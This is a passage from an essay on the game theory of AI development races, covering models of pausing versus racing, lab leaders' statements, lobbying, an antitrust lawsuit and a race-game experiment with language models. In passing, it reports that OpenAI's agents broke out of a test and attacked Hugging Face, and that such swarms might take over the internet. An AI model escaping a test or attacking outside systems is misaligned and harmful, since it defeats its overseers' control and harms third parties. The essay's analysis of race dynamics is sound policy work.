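A joint pause is stable if winning is worth less than about 63 percent as much as survival, but pausing while a rival races makes sense only if winning is worth less than about 11 percent as much.

Roussel and colleagues call these three worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. In their fourth world, Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind races to catch up. For example, suppose the leader would win nine times in ten if both states made the same choice. Once *C* is above about 1, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the state behind should keep racing until *C* is about 3.7. Between those values, the leader should pause even though its rival will probably refuse if asked to do the same.

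The results depend heavily on how much racing helps. In the level case above, a state that races against a paused rival wins 82 percent of the time. If greater uncertainty lowered that to 68 percent, the two limits would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2. The paper cites polls, open letters and AI safety summits as evidence that people see losing control as worse than they once did. This suggests that *C* is rising, but it doesn't show which of these limits *C* has passed.

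### Starting a race and continuing one

Tan's finding that shared ruin cancels out seems to contradict these models, in which restraint is stable if the catastrophe is bad enough. Tan explains that the RAND model describes countries choosing before a race begins, while his own describes a race already underway, in which the rival accelerates by default.

The same cancellation occurs in the RAND model. If one country accelerates, both bear the cost *K* whatever the other does, so *K* can't affect the other's choice. The models differ mainly in how much a single racer adds to the danger in each situation.

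| Model | Added by racing against a restrained rival | Added by racing against a racer | When joint restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | All of the risk | Nothing | Risk above *W* / (*W* + \|*D*\|) |
| Katzke and Futerman | Risks of war, lost control and domestic takeover | Probably less risk of war | Each state prefers not to build if the other won't |
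| Abraham and colleagues, single round | All of the cost *K* | Nothing | *K* above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) |
| Roussel and colleagues, level states | 12.3 points | 2.7 points | *C* above about 1.6 |

In the last row, racing adds some risk even when the rival also races, because a state that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time, and its system is then safe. This small added risk is why a large enough *C* can make it rational for a state to stop alone.

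The more a developer values survival, the more any risk it adds counts against racing. If the five founders in the original example valued survival at 1,000 instead of 100, the limits would fall from 6.9 and 1.8 points to about 0.75 and 0.18. A founder whose racing added 1 point of risk in either case should then restrain, whatever the others did. But where anyone's racing brings the full 20 percent risk, a founder who joins a race adds no risk, so higher stakes don't affect the decision to join. That founder should never start a race, but should stay in one that the others refuse to leave.

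Fudenberg and Koh find a similar gap between starting and continuing when firms can change speed at any time. In their model, a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's lowers them at a rate β. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed, so a firm that keeps pace with it gives up 1 − *g* of its speed. If both firms slow to that pace, each loses some of its own growth but suffers less from its rival's, so slowing together is better than racing together once the danger exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gets no such relief, so a leader whose rival always races gains from slowing down only when the danger exceeds (1 − *g*)α.

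In one of their examples, those limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Both firms would be better off pacing together. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race again, ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced all along, so it keeps racing.

Continuing is rational only if rivals won't stop, and a founder shouldn't assume they won't. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, a founder who stops alone gets 91 instead of 91.8. If stopping led the other four to stop too, the founder would get 96.9. A 14 percent chance of that would justify stopping first, provided the others didn't restart. Each would be tempted to, so they would need an enforceable agreement. In the stag hunt version, a chance of about 9 percent would be enough, and nobody would want to restart alone.

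A developer can also promise to hold back only if its rivals do. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states make this kind of conditional commitment, which would protect a cautious state from being the only one to hold back.

All of this assumes the developer knows whether a race is underway. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, a crash program by the United States would be closer to starting a race than to continuing one, and the full danger it created should count against it. Critics of a moratorium cite Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a road map to superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment. The announcement is good evidence of Alibaba's intentions, but weaker evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States held back.

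### Reaching a verdict

A developer can work through the comparison in five steps.

1. Say who is deciding and describe both options exactly, for example as delaying deployment by three months for testing.
2. Put values on winning, on a safe defeat and on catastrophe, using the decision-maker's own values and discount rate.
3. Estimate how racing would change the chance of winning and the probability of catastrophe, once for rivals who race and once for rivals who restrain.
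4. Work out the expected value of each option in both cases, and weight them by how likely each case is. If restraint would make rivals more likely to restrain, use different weights for the two options.
5. Repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest figures that seem plausible.

The last step often changes the answer. Suppose a founder in the original example expects the others to race, and thinks joining them would add between 0.5 and 3 points of risk. Racing is better by 1.3 at the low end and worse by 1.2 at the high end. The founder can't say whether racing is rational until somebody narrows that range.

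People who reason about races often confuse the risk added by starting a race with the risk added by joining one. In the stag hunt version, someone who starts the race adds 15 points of risk. It would be wrong to attribute those points to a founder who joins later, or for the founder who started the race to claim to have added nothing because everyone is racing now.

Supporters of a pause tend to compare a world where everyone races with one where nobody does, but no single developer can choose the second. Supporters of racing tend to overlook the possibility that the rival would have held back, and compare only winning with losing.

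Developers also overstate the prize by counting shared benefits such as new medicines. If those benefits made up 8 of the founders' 10 points, the limit against racers would fall from 1.8 points to about 0.33, and founders who each added 1 point should no longer join a full race.

A developer who tests only the next small step can pass the test every time and still end up taking a terrible risk, as Polborn's players did when they gradually reached 42 percent. The developer can avoid this by applying the test to the whole course of action, including the steps rivals would take in response.

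Finally, racing isn't necessarily in a developer's interest just because everyone else is doing it. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast in AI is "not clearly good, even selfishly", and admits that this is hard to convey when the companies say they are racing. Rivals' behavior is evidence about which of the two comparisons applies, but the rivals may have miscalculated.

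## Checking the answer against what developers say and do

Several people who run AI companies have said that AI could end humanity, and they are building it anyway. Each may want everyone to slow down but do better by racing while the others race. They may instead think the benefits outweigh the danger, in which case they would build at much the same pace without rivals. Or they may believe in the danger only shallowly, repeating the arguments without really expecting anyone to die.

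The explanations predict different behavior.

| Explanation | Attitude to limits on everyone | What would change the developer's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Trap | Works for them, and races until they arrive | An agreement that rivals will keep |
| Sincere judgment | Opposes them, unless they cost little | New evidence about the danger or the benefits |
| Shallow belief | May praise them, but makes little effort | A frightening event |

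One person can fit more than one row. For example, a founder in a trap has a strong motive to believe comforting things about the danger. Shallow belief also complicates the test for racing. Someone who quotes a 20 percent risk but really expects almost none isn't acting against their own beliefs by racing, so 20 percent is the wrong figure for judging whether they are rational.

Ordinary business motives are enough to explain why some executives race. In the discussion under Sharpe's essay, Barnett described the heads of Google and Microsoft as conventional chief executives who want profits and market share. Shulman agreed that most leaders of the largest technology companies see AI as a business and don't believe in AGI.

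### What the heads of the labs have said

Elon Musk once called AI "far more dangerous than nukes". *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes his June 2025 remark about being a participant instead of a spectator, which amounts to saying that he adds nothing to the risk. He also said AI would most likely be good, but that even if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen".

The second remark is a weak reason to build AI. If AI is coming anyway, spectators will see it too. Musk would need to build it in order to see it only if his company could bring its arrival forward into his lifetime, and then his taking part would make a difference after all.

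Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent in an interview that the same supplement quotes. His estimate seems to include disasters short of extinction. It also covers the total risk, so we can't infer from it how much Anthropic adds.

A person could accept such odds sincerely. In Jones's working paper, even the most cautious of the three planners would accept a 26.5 percent risk of extinction in exchange for fast growth and a halved death rate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But Jones's planner can only take the gamble or refuse it for good. A developer who would take it may still have good reason to spend another year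 making it safer first.

Amodei's reasons for not slowing down have changed. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he argued in January 2026 that slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. Only the January reason depends on rivals, since a developer with no competitors could have rejected a pause in 2023 for the first reason.

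In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test that summer and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

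Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. The last two would hold even without a race. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A lab that thought only about its rivals would have no reason to promise this, because it would expect them to build the same thing anyway.

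Amodei also thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people build AI, rather than being fixed like the odds in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He believes Anthropic's example improves other companies' behavior. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But if Anthropic's practices influence its rivals this much, its speed probably does too. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

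Shulman had described much the same position in 2025. He thought most lab leaders who expected to build AGI would not want an indefinite ban, even if they put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent, because they believed the benefits were greater, but that they would want a year or two for safety work if competition allowed it. On this view, they build AI because they sincerely judge it worth the risk, but competition traps them into building it faster than they would like.

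### Inventors who harmed themselves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book that *Making Sense of the Death Race* accompanies, think the idea of a trap contains only "a grain of truth". They point out that inventors have often hurt themselves when no rival was forcing them to.

Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury during decades of alchemy. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, argued that the evidence didn't prove cigarettes cause lung cancer, and later died of colon cancer.

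Fisher is the weakest example. Yudkowsky and Soares report that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39 percent more often than non-smokers. Even if smoking causes all of that difference, there is only about a 28 percent chance that it caused Fisher's cancer. The other cases show that clever people can be careless with their own lives, but four hand-picked cases can't show how common this is. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out an important difference. Fisher, Newton and Midgley persuaded themselves that something dangerous was safe, while many AI executives openly say their product is dangerous.

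They suggest that those executives, like others in the field, have got used to extreme risks. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over 50 years is below 1 in 100,000, and the low end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that. This comparison can't show whether labs accept the risk out of habit or because they are trapped in a race, since a trapped lab would accept the same risk. Their example from anesthesia is more useful, because no race had made anesthesiologists accept the deaths. For more than two decades, patients died in between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 operations, although doctors studied the problem extensively. Anesthesiologists thought this rate was low for medicine, but in the 1980s they cut it about a hundredfold with a simple set of monitoring standards.

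Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that some executives feel what they say they believe. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman said that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build some "great companies" first. Yudkowsky and Soares hear no grief or horror in that, and suspect he wasn't picturing his friends dead. But a joke like this is weak evidence of what someone believes, because people who work with danger often joke about it.

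Their point about who founds AI companies is harder to dismiss. They spoke to many of the founders beforehand, and say that the people who took the danger most seriously didn't start companies. If so, the heads of labs have been selected for taking the danger less seriously. As with the unilateralist's curse, they will probably underestimate it even if capable people are right about it on average, and even without pressure from rivals.

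They also argue that the common excuse about China came later, since OpenAI's founders didn't give it at the start. But Shulman notes that Musk helped found and fund OpenAI largely because he feared what Google's leaders would do with AGI. The shift from Google to China may mean that the fear of a rival was always an excuse, or just that the competition changed.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left OpenAI for Anthropic and then quit the industry in September 2026, disagrees that the belief is shallow. Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over (quoted in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, The Times of Israel). Coxon trained models at both companies and gave up a career over the danger, so this testimony deserves some weight. But it may describe researchers better than executives, and Coxon's departure is another case of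 the most worried people leaving the industry.

Altman's reaction to the Hugging Face attack could support either side. Axios reported that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused training. He had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, so perhaps he only now felt what he had long repeated. But an attack by OpenAI's own agents is also new evidence, and a sincere person should respond to it. It would help to know whether the caution lasts after the shock wears off.

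### Barnett's lobbying test

In May 2025, Barnett proposed a way to check whether labs are trapped in a race. If they preferred that everyone slow down but felt unable to do it alone, they should be lobbying for slower progress internationally while going as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying and concluded that the labs may not want development to be much slower.

That was a good test, and its result changed in 2026. Axios reported that on June 4 Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. When Amodei published his September essay, Altman wrote that he agreed and Musk wrote "Dario is right", but all three men's companies kept developing AI.

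Some of the lobbying was for safety rules, which a lab could want without wanting to go slower. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs promised to push for mandatory national safety requirements and to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). In June, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of unsafe models (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). His November proposals go further, with speed limits on AI that improves itself, and come much closer to what Barnett was looking for.

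Barnett may still have been right in 2025. If the labs then thought that a delay would achieve little, they all preferred the race to a joint slowdown and had no reason to lobby for one. Once they came to think that a delay would make AI much safer, each could want a joint slowdown and still not want to slow down alone. The labs would then have been sincere both when they didn't lobby in 2025 and when they did the following year.

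### Other reasons to ask for limits

A lab might also ask for limits because they would help it beat its rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company made its June appeal days after reportedly filing for that sale, at a valuation near $1 trillion. The headline of a Washington Examiner column, *Anthropic Armageddon*, called Amodei's fears a convenient way to crush the competition.

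This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why competitors agreed. A leader might want costly rules that keep newcomers out, or a freeze that preserves its lead. Musk and Altman would have no reason to help Anthropic do that. But they might like a speed limit that binds the leader first and gives them time to catch up. So each company could have a selfish reason to support slowing down in general, and their interests would conflict only when somebody proposed exact terms. A lab that accepted terms under which it expected to lose ground would give much better evidence that it wanted everyone to be safer.

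Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping American export controls. The controls slow a rival and leave Anthropic free to continue, so any developer that wants to win could support them, even if it wouldn't accept a limit on itself.

Resistance to limits has been strong, especially in Washington. President Trump said in September that the people raising fears about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins". In the first remark he judges the danger to be small, which is the kind of disagreement Barnett had in mind, and in the second he is talking about the prize. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driver's licenses (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*).

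*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* observes that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, also cite the risk of falling behind competitors. That is a good argument against limiting only American labs, but not against limits that bind everyone. A government that makes it sincerely should be seeking an international agreement. Companies' actions should also be checked against their words, because a company can publicly support a federal rule while paying lobbyists to weaken a stricter one elsewhere. Barnett's test should therefore count a lab's efforts both for and against regulation.

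### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which is a problem for rival companies that want to slow down together. In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government to help the labs talk to each other, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules, but that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to start.

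The two positions are compatible if one is about precautions a lab can take alone and the other is about agreements between labs. A lab can test its models for longer or let in outside inspectors on its own. A promise to train more slowly if a competitor does the same is much closer to the kind of agreement that antitrust law covers. Altman's reply is a reminder that the trap, if there is one, doesn't excuse a lab from precautions it could reasonably take alone.

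On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). They allege that the leaders' public replies to Amodei on September 12 were part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They trace the alleged coordination to the July petition, in which employees described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

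These are allegations, so the lawsuit doesn't prove that the labs agreed on anything or that any of them slowed down. But it makes the trap more plausible, because in most models of racing the players would escape by making a binding agreement, and such an agreement between the labs could be illegal. The exemption also looks unlikely. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

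### How much to count words

A lab gives up little by publicly supporting a slowdown, and may gain good publicity. Suppose someone thinks a lab is equally likely to be trapped or to have no wish to slow down. If a trapped lab would publicly support limits 90 percent of the time and the other kind of lab 60 percent of the time, hearing that support should raise the probability that the lab is trapped only from 50 to 60 percent.

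Sacrifices should count for more than speeches because they should better distinguish a trapped lab from the other kind. If, to use invented figures, a trapped lab would take some expensive step half the time and the other kind only a tenth of the time, seeing that step as well would raise the probability that the lab is trapped to about 88 percent.

The labs had taken a few such steps by November 2026. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-level access who check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also said it would put off going public in 2026 while continuing its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

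Puel calls Anthropic's unilateral measures modest, and none of these steps requires a lab to train models more slowly. That doesn't prove bad faith, because a trapped lab keeps racing until its rivals are bound too. But it should be willing to support anything that makes a joint limit possible, including inspectors, since rivals won't keep to a limit they can't check. The evidence would be stronger if a lab committed in advance to a specific limit that took effect as soon as named competitors accepted it.

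### An experiment with people and language models

Laboratory games allow a more controlled check because the experimenter knows the exact danger and prize. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven language models played the simulated race from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with how people had played it earlier.

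Two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round, without seeing the other's choice first. A safe choice moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also give a higher immediate payoff, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player is safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other is unsafe. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100, and players who tie split it.

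The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they have earned. The probability of the setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser gets no prize but runs no risk of the setback. The table gives the average share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
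| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

People chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it, as one would expect in a trap. These patterns come from exploratory analysis. The planned comparison of the two higher levels of risk found no clear difference.

The models' choices are harder to interpret. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. That model isn't among the seven in the table, but the result is a reason not to treat a model's moves as a considered attitude to risk. The moves also provide no evidence about the beliefs of the people who run the companies that made the models.

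The human results don't show recklessness either, because some unsafe play is sensible even in the most dangerous version of the game, where the maximum risk is 90 percent. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 each. If one of them instead chooses unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99.

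The experiment can't settle why AI developers race, because only the winner faces its danger, whereas extinction would kill the losers too. Suppose the opponent chooses unsafe in all nine rounds. A player who stays safe loses the race but avoids the danger and keeps 5.4 for certain, only slightly less than the 6.8 that a player who also chooses unsafe every time can expect. If both players instead shared a single 90 percent risk of losing everything, choosing unsafe would still be worth 6.8, but staying safe would be worth only 0.54.

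Because of that difference, losing the game is safer than losing a real race, so the game may understate the pressure to keep up. A better experiment would apply the setback to both players and let them vote on a binding limit before the race. Players trapped in the race would vote for the limit, then race if the vote failed.
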